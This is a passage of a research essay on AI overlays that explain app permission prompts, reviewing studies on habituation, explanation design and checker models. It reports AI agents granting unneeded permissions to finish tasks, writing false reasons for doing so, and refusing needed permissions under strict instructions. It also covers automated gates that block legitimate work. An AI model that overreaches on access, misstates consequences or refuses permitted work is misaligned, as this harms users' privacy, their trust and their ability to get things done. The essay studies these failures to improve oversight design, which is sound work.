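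An earlier experiment in the same paper compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked "reasonable". Similarly, the overlay text "we are allowing the microphone so that we can finish setting the alarm" describes a reasonable-sounding process but omits the consequence of allowing the microphone.

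Hossain and colleagues reported that people's confidence was better calibrated with the consequence view, which seems to conflict with this result. The Brier score, which measures how far people's stated confidence was from what turned out to be true, was 0.143 with the consequence view and 0.164 with the log (lower is better). But a Brier score also improves when people make more correct decisions, so it doesn't show how confident they were when they were wrong. The statements in that experiment were also always correct, so it couldn't show whether people would trust a false one. Hossain and colleagues say the next step should be to test whether people notice deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

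That experiment would be especially useful for overlays. An imperfect model could still help people if they catch most of its false explanations. Otherwise, the benefit depends almost entirely on how often the model is right.

### Habituation

Even a correct explanation helps only if people read it. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested consent dialogues on real users of an online service and found that people accepted more readily when a dialogue looked like familiar boilerplate, such as a software licence. Users had learned this habit from other dialogues, so they could also skip an overlay's explanation the first time they see it if it looks like text they usually skip.

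People do heed some warnings, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a large field study of browser security warnings, found that a warning's effect depended strongly on its design.

Programmers who use AI agents provide the most detailed recent evidence, because they may see dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

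The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the conventional prompt. The tasks and participants were different, but people have less reason to stay alert when dangerous requests are rare than when they make up half of all requests.

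Anthropic had an interest in making human review look bad, because it was using these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated filter, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than usual. Neither point easily explains why the testers did worse later in a session, though tiredness could have contributed to that decline as well as habituation.

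The company also reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and give users more information about the direction of the work. They also contain more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that users read them more carefully.

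Something similar may happen over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period.

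Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. But the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. If the code got better, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable. The Anthropic experiment avoids this problem because the planted command was always dangerous.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or need to keep working, not because they trust the agent more. If a user has approved ten camera requests without reading them, an overlay that learned from past behaviour could easily conclude, wrongly, that the user wants to approve the eleventh.

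Too many prompts and too little information can make each other worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users didn't want to answer hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Explaining the consequences would supply that missing information, but adding an explanation to every prompt would make hundreds of prompts even harder to get through.

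Ordinary phone and computer users see far fewer permission prompts than these programmers, so their attention may decline more slowly. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues can't show how quickly attention declines, because each person made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. Nobody knows whether the consequence view would still reduce unsafe approvals after a month of daily use.

### Personal examples

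One possible remedy is to make the consequence harder to skim over. Harbach and colleagues designed a version of Android's permission screen that illustrated requests with data from the user's own phone (*Using Personal Examples to Improve Risk Communication for Security and Privacy Decisions*, 2014). For example, it could show one of the user's photos next to a request for access to stored files. People made more privacy-conscious choices when they saw these examples.

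More cautious choices aren't always better. Seeing a picture of their children might put someone off a photo-backup program they need, as well as a quiz app that doesn't need their photos. A good test would include both kinds of request and count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, as Hossain and colleagues did.

An overlay would also need access to the user's photos to show one, and that access would itself put the user's privacy at risk, especially if the picture were sent to a company's servers. An overlay could instead use a concrete example that isn't personal: "This includes pictures of documents, such as your passport, if you have photographed them." This would be less effective than a real photo, and Harbach and colleagues' result doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain.

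### Forced pauses

Another remedy is to make people think before they can accept an AI system's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that required people to make their own decision first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation alone, but people liked the most effective ones least.

An overlay could display the question "Do you want this app to be able to use your microphone?" before highlighting either button. The user would then have to form an opinion before seeing anything that looked like a recommendation. Delaying the highlight by a few seconds would be simpler, but the user might spend those seconds waiting for it to appear.

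People who take longer over a decision don't necessarily think about it more carefully. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved more unsafe requests with the log than with the consequence view, even though they spent longer on each decision. In the study by Yu and colleagues, code reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 while their comments became fewer and shorter, though the code was probably waiting in a queue for most of that time. Most parents failed the privacy-policy quiz on their first attempt even after the slideshow with forced delays.

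A pause is more likely to help if people have a useful question to think about. Pauses would also have to be rare, because a user who faces the same question at every prompt will probably learn to answer it without thinking, and people who dislike the pauses may turn off the overlay's explanations.

### Claims that the user can check

The consequence view let reviewers open the recorded steps behind each statement. This feature follows from the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations should make checking easier. But Hossain and colleagues changed the organisation, wording and links together, so their experiment can't show whether the links helped.

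Links to evidence may make people more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked claims in an AI model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used this interface, but they didn't rely on its answers significantly less, and their confidence didn't change significantly. With a group this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

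People also check more in a laboratory than they would at home. Many participants in the controlled experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redid the agent's task themselves in a browser, which may be one reason the two interfaces produced similar accuracy. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

Checks at a permission prompt have to be very quick. A user can compare the publisher's name in an explanation with the name on the prompt in a second or two, but can't check a claim that a clock app never records conversations, however many links the overlay provides. The developer's own privacy policy would only repeat the promise.

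The claim that the alarm will work without the microphone is unusually easy to check. The user can press "Deny", set an alarm for one minute ahead and see whether it rings. If the overlay was wrong, the user has lost a minute and can still grant the permission. Approving first would not test the claim, because the alarm would ring whether or not it needs the microphone.

Refusing a permission at first can make it harder to grant later. After repeated refusals, Android can stop an app from asking again, and the user then has to turn the permission on in the settings. Someone who later decides they want to stop alarms by voice would need directions to the right switch, which an overlay is well suited to give.

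## Whether an AI model can state the consequences correctly

A screenshot contains only a little of the information needed to explain the clock app's microphone request correctly: what the permission technically allows, what the app will do with it, whether the alarm needs it, and what this user would object to.

| What the explanation needs | At the microphone prompt | What a screenshot reveals |
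|---|---|---|
| What the permission allows | The app can use the microphone until the user turns the permission off | The name of the permission |
| What the app will do with it | Whether it listens only for "Stop" | The developer's stated reason, if there is one |
| Whether the task needs it | The alarm rings without it | Sometimes the task, but not how the app behaves after a refusal |
| What this user minds | A therapist may not want a live microphone on the desk | Almost nothing |

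The overlay's model has to fill the gaps from the conversation, its general knowledge or guesswork. The explanation reads much the same whichever the model used.

### What the permission allows

Reading a permission request is easier for an AI model than explaining its consequences. *SCOPE* tested four models on 100 screenshots of permission requests, and all four identified the permission every time. They were less reliable at copying the developer's stated reason for the request. An early version of GPT-4 with vision copied 98% of the reasons exactly, but Claude 3 Sonnet copied only 65%. Those models are old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

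A model needs general knowledge to explain what an app can do based on the word "microphone". Phones have a limited number of sensitive permissions, and Apple and Google document them publicly, so a capable model should usually know what each one allows.

Models have been worse at judging how much a consequence matters. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate the impact of actions in phone apps, such as sending a message or changing account details, as minimal, moderate or significant. The best, a version of GPT-4 that could see the screen, matched human ratings 58% of the time, even with worked examples and a list of things to consider. The models were also only 47% to 67% accurate at classifying how easily someone could undo an action.

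The models often overstated small effects. GPT-4, for example, rated the impact of clearing a calculator's empty history as significant. An overlay with that habit would warn people about harmless requests and speed up habituation. These models are too old to be a good guide to current ones. But better models won't remove the difficulty that human raters sometimes disagreed about whether an impact was moderate or significant.

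### What the app will do with the access

The developer's reason for a permission request is usually the only evidence on the screen about what the app will do, and it is often missing or incomplete. *SCOPE* (November 2026) examined 600 popular apps from the Chinese market. Researchers tried each app by hand for at least five minutes while monitoring software recorded which parts of its code read sensitive data. The apps made 1,031 permission requests, and 158 (15%) came with no reason. Of the 873 reasons given, 43 were too vague, such as "to provide better services", and 18 exaggerated the need for the permission or pressured the user.

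The researchers judged 246 of the reasons (28%) incomplete, notably because they didn't mention third-party code. Most apps contain software packages from other companies, for advertising or counting users, and on Android these packages get every permission the user grants the app. One navigation app's stated reason for requesting the user's location was "for route planning and nearby vehicle finding", but an advertising package from the Chinese company ByteDance was also reading the location in the background.

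Suppose an overlay rewords that reason as "This lets the app plan your route and find vehicles near you." The sentence is clear and accurate, but like the original, it leaves out the advertising. A more capable model would write a smoother paraphrase with the same omission, because the missing fact isn't in the screenshot.

The true share of incomplete reasons in these apps may be higher than 28%, since a few minutes of use won't trigger everything an app does. But the researchers did the labelling themselves, and apps from other markets may differ.

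A model does much better with evidence from the running app. In 50 cases, the researchers gave GPT-4o a record of the code that had read the data, and it inferred the real purpose in 38 of them. When it also had the app's store description and privacy policy, it got 46 right. An overlay has no such record, and an app normally can't read the data until the user has approved the request.

A model could fairly reliably alert the user when an app has given no specific reason, even though the model can't supply the real one. On a set of 100 reasons, half of them faulty, the open model Qwen3-32B matched the researchers' verdict 93.5% of the time. GPT-4o caught every faulty reason but also flagged 23% of the good ones.

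*SCOPE* also generates improved explanations. Thirty people compared five of these with the originals and preferred the new version in 127 of 150 comparisons. But they only chose the text that seemed clearer and made no decisions about permissions. They also had no way of knowing which text was more accurate, so they might have preferred a fluent paraphrase of a misleading reason just as often.

### Whether the task needs the permission

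*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently*, the August 2026 study that is the source of the alarm example, tested how well AI agents judge whether a task needs a permission. The researchers gave four models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite) 67 tasks in a calendar, a clock, a contacts app, a music player and Zoom. They inserted a permission prompt at the third step of each task.

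The prompts came in four levels. For the clock app, notifications were needed, and location was convenient because it let the app update time zones. Access to contacts, for sharing alarms with friends, was irrelevant, and access to the microphone was excessive. Every model did every task once at each level, for a total of 1,072 trials. The agents received the text of the prompt as well as the screenshot, so illegible text can't explain their mistakes.

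The table shows how often each model pressed "Allow". The last three columns combine the study's results for the five apps.

| Model | Needed | Convenient | Irrelevant | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 71% | 69% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% | 74% | 57% | 38% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74% | 39% | 32% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 43% | 22% | 12% |

Three of the models approved fewer requests as the requests became less reasonable, so their decisions partly reflected what the tasks needed. Gemini hardly distinguished between convenient and excessive requests. The two most careful models, Doubao and GPT-5, also failed to grant between a quarter and a third of the permissions the tasks needed. In the clock app, Qwen3-VL allowed microphone access half the time, and Doubao failed to allow notifications more than half the time.

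In a matched test during calendar tasks, researchers changed only the name of the app requesting a permission and kept the permission and the stated reason the same. The agents approved 26 of 32 requests from the calendar and none from a music player called PiMusic. They didn't simply trust the calendar more, because during music tasks they approved 9 of 32 requests from the calendar and 12 of 32 from PiMusic. It is sensible to be suspicious of a music player that interrupts a calendar task, but the agents also seem to have treated a fitting name as proof that the task needed the access, which it isn't.

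The task also affected the agents' decisions when the prompt stayed the same. The researchers wrote a deliberately odd request to give the calendar access to the user's contacts so that it could share playlists. The agents approved it in 6 of 41 trials during music tasks and in 43 of 56 during calendar tasks, although no calendar task involved playlists. During calendar tasks, they also approved a more natural request, for the user's location to suggest nearby venues, in 38 of 56 trials, although those tasks didn't require the location.

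Three of the models wrote out their reasoning about the playlist request. This reasoning may not reflect how the models really decided, but an overlay's explanation would be the same kind of text, and some of what the models wrote was false. Gemini's reasoning in one trial included "The app can't function properly without it", which, if displayed in an overlay, would wrongly tell the user that a calendar can't work without their contacts. In another trial, it called the request for contacts a notification request. Qwen3-VL's reasoning described access to contacts as "not directly related to editing the event", but the model then approved it as "a safe choice".

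The study scored decisions, not explanations, so it can't show how often a model would make such false statements to a user who asked what a permission was for. It does show that a model needs more than the full text of the prompt.

### Why telling a model to check can block legitimate requests

The researchers tried to fix this by instructing the model to check whether the task needs the permission. One instruction was short and included the question "does my current task actually require this?" The other was a stricter, four-step instruction to press "Deny" unless the permission was strictly necessary.

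| Model | Needed requests granted: no instruction | Short | Strict | Unneeded requests granted: no instruction | Short | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94% | 32% | 69% | 23% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% | 93% | 53% | 56% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74% | 68% | 28% | 27% | 16% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 35% | 16% | 26% | 3% | 0% |

The short instruction worked quite well for Gemini and Qwen3-VL. The strict instruction nearly eliminated unneeded grants but also made all four models refuse many permissions that the tasks needed.

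The study doesn't establish why, but one likely reason is that "strictly necessary" can mean necessary for the next step or for the result the user wants. An agent can save an alarm without allowing notifications, but the alarm won't alert anyone. The results for different apps fit this reading. Under the strict instruction, three of the models still always let the music player read the user's files, and GPT-5 did so 83% of the time. A song can't play without its file, so this permission is necessary for the next step. But no model allowed the clock's notifications more than half the time, and GPT-5 never did.

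The researchers then tried an instruction that told the model to think about the outcome the user expects and gave alarm notifications as an example. Gemini granted the clock's notifications 82% of the time with this instruction, up from 33% with the strict one. GPT-5's rate rose only from 0% to 36%. The new instruction ended with "When uncertain, deny", which may have kept GPT-5's rate low.

Some of the refusals were also more reasonable than the scores suggest. The study treated notifications as needed for every calendar task, but one was to add the note "Hello" to an existing event.

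An overlay can avoid part of this problem because it doesn't have to choose between "Allow" and "Deny". It can explain that the app will save the alarm either way but needs notifications to alert the user. To do that, the model still has to work out how the app behaves if the user denies permission.

### Can a tool built to finish tasks advise impartially?

Developers mostly judge agents by whether they finish tasks, which rewards getting past a permission prompt quickly. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) found that agents tend to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Nine leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed this tendency 81% of the time on average across 90 computer tasks designed to elicit it. The rate is presumably lower for ordinary tasks.

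However, a focus on finishing the task can't fully explain the unneeded approvals, because pressing "Deny" also removes the prompt. In one trial, Qwen3-VL denied the calendar app's request for access to contacts because doing so would let it continue. An agent that correctly predicts that the task will work either way can deny the request to protect the user's privacy and still finish.

The bias matters when the agent doesn't know whether to approve a permission. Wrongly refusing one may make the task fail, which everyone can see, but if the agent wrongly approves one, the task succeeds and the harm appears later or never. A developer who looks only at completed tasks will therefore tend to favour models that approve when in doubt.

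An overlay's maker has a similar incentive, even though the user does the clicking. Users who get stuck after following advice to refuse will blame the overlay, but they probably won't connect targeted advertisements to something they approved earlier.

So a model that is guiding someone through a task may not give impartial advice about a permission needed to continue. Strict instructions don't make it impartial either. With them, GPT-5 went from granting about two-thirds of the needed permissions to about one-sixth, which is a bias toward refusal.

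### What this user minds

An overlay could find out what a user minds by asking about their preferences or by learning from their past choices. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach by asking 307 smartphone users four questions about their attitudes to sharing information. The users then decided on permission requests from 14 popular apps. GPT-4o matched their individual decisions 66.49% of the time without their answers and 70.42% with them. Answering the questions took a median of about eight minutes, which is a lot of effort for a gain of about four percentage points.

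Individual results varied widely around the averages. The personalised model's choices matched one person's on every decision and another's on only 22%. Personalisation raised agreement most for people who had strong views and acted on them. For some others, including people whose choices contradicted what they had written, it lowered agreement, in one case by 33 points.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a person's earlier decisions, and those of similar people, to predict whether that person would let an AI agent share a particular piece of data, such as a passport number. Their system was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the roughly one-quarter of requests where it was most confident.

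Without any earlier decisions to go on, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. That is slightly worse than always predicting "share", since people had agreed to share in 69% of the cases. The researchers counted only firm answers ("always share" or "never share"), and less settled preferences are probably harder to predict.

A model can predict a person's choice perfectly and still misstate its consequences. Wu and colleagues asked participants which data a task needed and which they would share. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they thought the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they recognized that it didn't. A model trained to agree with participants who misjudged what the task needed would learn to repeat their mistake, whereas correctly telling them that the data was unnecessary might have changed their minds.

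People overshared in the other study too. Groschupp and colleagues included six requests that they considered clearly unnecessary, and participants refused them only 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three, apparently because some of the requests sounded plausible. For example, a model could infer that a booking app needs the user's location because it deals with places.

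The researchers also showed participants the personalised GPT-4o's reasons for its decisions. In 611 cases, the person had allowed something the model would deny, or the reverse. After reading the model's reasons, people sided with it 49% of the time. They did so more often when the model was stricter than they had been (about 60%) than when it was more permissive (27%). Groschupp and colleagues say they can't tell whether the reasons were correct or just persuasive, so some people may have changed their minds because they relied too much on the model.

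Apps and websites can also display text that misleads the model, a risk that Groschupp and colleagues left out of their study.

### Better facts, separate advice and admitted gaps

An overlay could get some facts from the operating system instead of an image, such as which program is requesting which permission and how long the grant will last. Experts could write and check a short description of each permission once, so that a model wouldn't have to compose a new one every time. This would prevent most mistakes about what a permission allows.

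Android's privacy dashboard and Apple's App Privacy Report show people how apps have used their permissions, but only afterwards. A testing organisation could run popular apps in advance, as *SCOPE* did, and publish a list of which companies' code reads the user's location. The overlay could then look up a navigation app in this list before the user approves anything. The list would need frequent updates because apps change, and it would miss uses that the tests didn't trigger.

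Another remedy is to use a separate model, or a separate call to the same model, for advice about permissions. The best-tested version is a check designed by Wang and colleagues, which judges the options from a text list without access to the page. They tested the parts of the check using the small model Qwen3.5-9B on tasks that needed one permission. Without a check, the agent finished with exactly the right access 57% of the time. With a second call that was given the user's instruction and the agent's choice, but not the other options, the figure was 56%. Adding the list of options raised it to 87%, and letting the agent and the check reconsider when they disagreed raised it to 97%. The full check needed about four calls to the model per task instead of three.

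The separate checker in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* did much worse. In a small test on calendar tasks, it blocked all 32 unneeded requests but approved only 4 of 32 needed ones. Much of the difference is probably due to its instructions, which were to refuse anything optional, privacy-sensitive or uncertain. That covers most permissions. The checker that Wang and colleagues built had to choose the best of several options, one of which always gave exactly the access the task needed. Real prompts often have no such option, so that checker would probably do worse on them.

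Newer models may need less help. When told to work out what the task required and check its own choice, GPT6-Luna picked the right access in at least 98% of single-permission tasks, even when the page's design favoured broad access. On tasks with two permissions, its score fell to 80% under the most manipulative design, and the separate check raised it to 100%. But the strongest models often run on a company's servers, so using one may mean sending the company pictures of the user's screen.

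A separate model used to state the consequences is less biased toward finishing the task, and a large blue button can't influence it if it isn't shown the button. But it has no more information about the app than the first model did. If the first model leaves something out when it lists the options, the second may not detect the omission.

An overlay should therefore show plainly when something is unknown, but designers can't rely on the model to detect those cases. In the study by Groschupp and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence tended to be higher for decisions on which more people agreed, so it was somewhat useful for deciding when to leave the choice to the user. GPT-4.1's confidence averaged 97% and had no clear relation to how many people agreed.

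The overlay's maker can identify many of the gaps in advance because they are the same for nearly every app. For the navigation app, the overlay could show: "The developer says this is for planning routes. Other companies' code in the app could also use your location, and I can't see whether it does." A person could write and check all of that text once, except the developer's reason, so the model wouldn't have to guess.

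## When an overlay should explain and what it should say

An overlay has six options when the clock app asks for microphone access. It can point at "Allow" without explaining anything. It can explain the request as part of a policy of explaining every step, or of explaining only steps with serious consequences. It can explain the request but leave both buttons unmarked, recommend an answer, or decline to guide the user through granting access. The overlay can use different options at different prompts, so its maker needs a rule for choosing between them as well as a view of each one's merits.

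### Six policies

Pointing without explaining is the fastest policy, and it can't give users a false account of what an app does. It suits an administrator setting up a tenth Mac, and it suits most of the work that overlays do, where mistakes such as picking the wrong font are easy to undo. At a permission prompt, though, drawing a box around "Allow" amounts to advising the user to approve a request that the assistant hasn't assessed. Apple already forbids developers to point at that button on their own tracking requests.

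If an overlay explains every step, nobody has to decide beforehand which steps matter, so no dangerous step is left unexplained by mistake. The closest test is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. One group had to approve or refuse all 18 of its actions. For another group, an AI model let eight actions through and asked them about the other ten.

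People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task, compared with 53.9% for people who decided on ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model had passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, so the eight additional questions covered no others, and they took about 22 seconds. The session was too short to show how constant questions affect people's attention over weeks, but many of the programmers described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* had turned off their agents' prompts altogether.

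Explaining only the consequential steps saves users' attention, but someone or something has to identify those steps. The same study of 113 people tested an AI classifier that used the names and descriptions of agents' tools to sort them by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation of a rule blocking one category, the classifier missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly blocked 4% of those that didn't. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the classifier was sometimes confident when it was wrong.

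Permissions should be easier to sort, since an operating system has a limited list of them and a person could rate each one once. Consequential screens that aren't permission prompts, such as the one with the tick box that makes an Amazon storage folder public, are harder to catch.

An overlay could also let users choose in advance which permissions they want explained, but many might select all of them. In the same study, another 35 participants set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests that reached them and blocked only about 40% of all the overreach. Some of them joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is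 less reliable.

Explaining without marking either button gives the user the facts and removes the implied recommendation. The consequence view in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* similarly described what approval would do and left the decision to the reviewer. The best objection is that the user asked for help finding a control. That matters little on a prompt with two buttons side by side, but accessibility access on a Mac has a single switch deep in the settings, and a user who can't find it would be stuck. The overlay could explain first and mark the switch once the user confirms they want the permission. A blind user would need to hear the explanation and then which key to press for each answer.

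An overlay could reasonably recommend an answer, because many people want advice and models often give sensible advice. Groschupp and colleagues found that models agreed with the majority of participants on up to 86% of phone permission decisions. They also estimated that models succeeded 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of request, by a broader measure that combined users' preferences with the researchers' view of clear-cut cases. Even advice that succeeds 79% of the time could help someone who doesn't know what to press.

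But a recommendation can hide disagreement. Three safety experts reviewed the requests used in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently*. Pairs of experts agreed 96% of the time on whether an agent should allow a request by itself, but only 75% of the time on how necessary the permission was. One dispute was over whether a contacts app needs access to the phone just to look up a number. Recommendations work best when the facts clearly favor one choice, for example when a website falsely claims that visitors must allow notifications to watch a video.

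Refusing to guide the user could stop a fraud, since a victim who can't find the accessibility switch can't turn it on for a scam caller. But the caller will give directions instead, and disabled people who need the permission would lose help. Refusing whenever the evidence is incomplete also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues built an automatic gate that blocked an agent's action if a monitor detected a violation or couldn't assess the action. With complete records, the gate reduced the share of 120 legitimate tasks that one agent completed from 86.7% to 83.3%. With partial records, the share fell to 76.7%. An overlay nearly always has partial records, so its maker should reserve refusal for cases with some sign of fraud.

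### When an explanation is worth its cost

Suppose that a share *p* of the requests at some kind of prompt are bad, meaning that the user would be better off refusing them. Approving a bad request does harm *h*, and refusing a good one costs *b*, both measured in seconds of the user's time. An explanation adds *t* seconds to the decision. It reduces the share of bad requests that people approve by *u*, but it also reduces the share of good requests that they approve by *g*. The overlay should explain when:

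*p* × *h* × *u* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *g*

The left side is the average harm the explanation prevents per prompt. The right side is the time everyone spends on it, plus what people lose by refusing something they should have approved.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides example figures. Compared with a conventional prompt, the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%, so *u* is 0.308. It also reduced approvals of harmless requests from 91.7% to 85.8%, so *g* is 0.059, and added 16.9 seconds to the median decision time. Suppose also that wrongly refusing a request loses the user 60 seconds, roughly the time needed to find the right setting and turn the permission on.

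If one request in a hundred is bad, the right side is 16.9 + 0.99 × 60 × 0.059, or about 20.4 seconds. The left side is 0.01 × 0.308 × *h*, which equals the right side when *h* is about 6,600 seconds. The explanation is therefore worthwhile if the user would lose more than about 1.8 hours by approving a bad request.

| Share of requests that are bad | Harm at which explaining breaks even |
|---|---|
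| 0.1% | 18 hours |
| 1% | 1.8 hours |
| 10% | 11 minutes |
| 50% | 2 minutes |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for overlays. They come from people approving an agent's actions, and the two interfaces differed in both how much information they gave and how they presented it.

The table still shows that the value of an explanation depends heavily on the kind of prompt. A fraudster with control of someone's computer might steal the equivalent of 100 hours' pay. At that level of harm, an explanation is worthwhile even if only one request in 5,400 is fraudulent. A request for accessibility access from an unfamiliar program probably meets that threshold. A request from a well-known developer's clock app probably doesn't, because misuse is unlikely and might never hurt the user.

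For the clock app, a shorter explanation might be worthwhile. "Your alarm will ring without this" takes about two seconds to read. If it prevented as many unsafe approvals as the full consequence view, it would break even at about half an hour of harm when 1% of requests are bad. Nobody has tested whether it would, and a shorter prompt isn't always a better use of time. In the same experiment, the prompt that added only the exact details of the action took 7.1 seconds longer than the conventional one but prevented far fewer unsafe approvals than the consequence view. Its break-even harm is about 1.9 hours, nearly the same as for the consequence view.

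If an overlay will display the facts anyway, there is little reason not to organise them around the consequence. The consequence view was about five seconds quicker than the chronological log, which contained the same facts. On these figures, the time saved outweighs the few additional refusals, even if the consequence view prevented no more unsafe approvals than the log.

If a wrong refusal wastes an hour instead of a minute, the break-even harm at 1% rises from 1.8 hours to about 20 hours. Someone who refuses notifications for an alarm could miss a flight and lose much more than an hour. An explanation that makes people warier should therefore also include what they would lose by refusing.

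Makers would have to estimate *p*, and they could disagree about what counts as a bad request. In the study of the simulated assistant, calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because the task hadn't asked for it, but many travellers would be glad of the call, and well over 80% of participants allowed it.

The rule also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out habituation and overstates the value of frequent explanations. And it assumes the explanation is correct. If false reassurance led people to approve more bad requests, *u* would be negative, and explaining would do the most damage at the prompts where the harm is greatest.

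### A model for timing checks on an agent

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out a more detailed version of this trade-off in *When Should Users Check?*, for AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When the final result looked wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

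The model turns this behaviour into a scheduling problem. Each step has some probability of success, and once one step fails, the model counts everything after it as wrong. After any step, the system can either continue or ask the user to check. For each possible gap between two checks, the model adds up:

- the time the user needs to confirm that the work so far is right
- the time needed to find the first error and redo the work from there, weighted by the probability that the first error occurs at each step
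- the expected time for the rest of the task

The model works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, so someone who checks only at the end will usually have to go back.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent doing online shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and only 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Thirty-nine participants preferred scheduled checks. The experiment didn't include a group that checked every step, so it shows only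 that some checks in the middle are better than none.

Two of the model's assumptions don't hold at a permission prompt. The first is that the user can recognise an error by looking at the result, but the screen after "Allow" looks the same whether or not the grant was wise. The second is that the agent can redo a bad step, but turning off a microphone permission doesn't retrieve a recording already made. The model also counts only time, so it would schedule few checks for a very reliable agent, even if one step gave away access to a bank account.

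An overlay can't safely rely on users to know when to check. Participants expected few checks for a simple task like filling a shopping cart, but agents often failed at it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. An overlay's maker could adopt this idea by always explaining certain permissions, such as accessibility access.

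### Quieter prompts

Some requests don't deserve an interruption. *"Shhh...be Quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (2021) reports Google data showing that 74% of permission prompts in the Chrome browser were requests to send notifications. Users granted only 10% of those on desktop and 21% on Android.

Chrome now "quiets" many such requests. It blocks the request by default and shows a small label beside the address bar, which the user can ignore or click to allow the request. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) explain in *Don't Interrupt Me* how Chrome decides which requests to quiet. It always quiets requests from the websites whose requests users grant least often, and all notification requests for users who have chosen quieter messages. Otherwise, if a user has seen at least four ordinary prompts in the past 28 days, a small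 AI model on the computer predicts whether they will grant this one. The model uses the type of permission, how the user has answered recent prompts, and whether they had just clicked or typed something on the page, but not the website's content.

In a sample of more than 20 million requests, the model handled 43% of notification requests and 24% of location requests. Of those it handled, it quieted 96% of the notification requests and 81% of the location requests. Users granted 1% of the quieted requests, so the model's precision was 99%.

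That figure may overstate how well the model works, because a quieted request is harder to grant. Harbach and colleagues also surveyed 13,109 Chrome users just after a quieted request had appeared. About half (51%) said they hadn't noticed it, and only 40% could pick out a useful first step for overriding the block. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to allow the website's request after all. Some of the people counted as not wanting to give permission may not have known how. Only 1.3% of the people invited took the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

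Even so, 84% of them found the quieting at least moderately helpful, and only 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. Those who felt uneasy most often complained about a lack of control.

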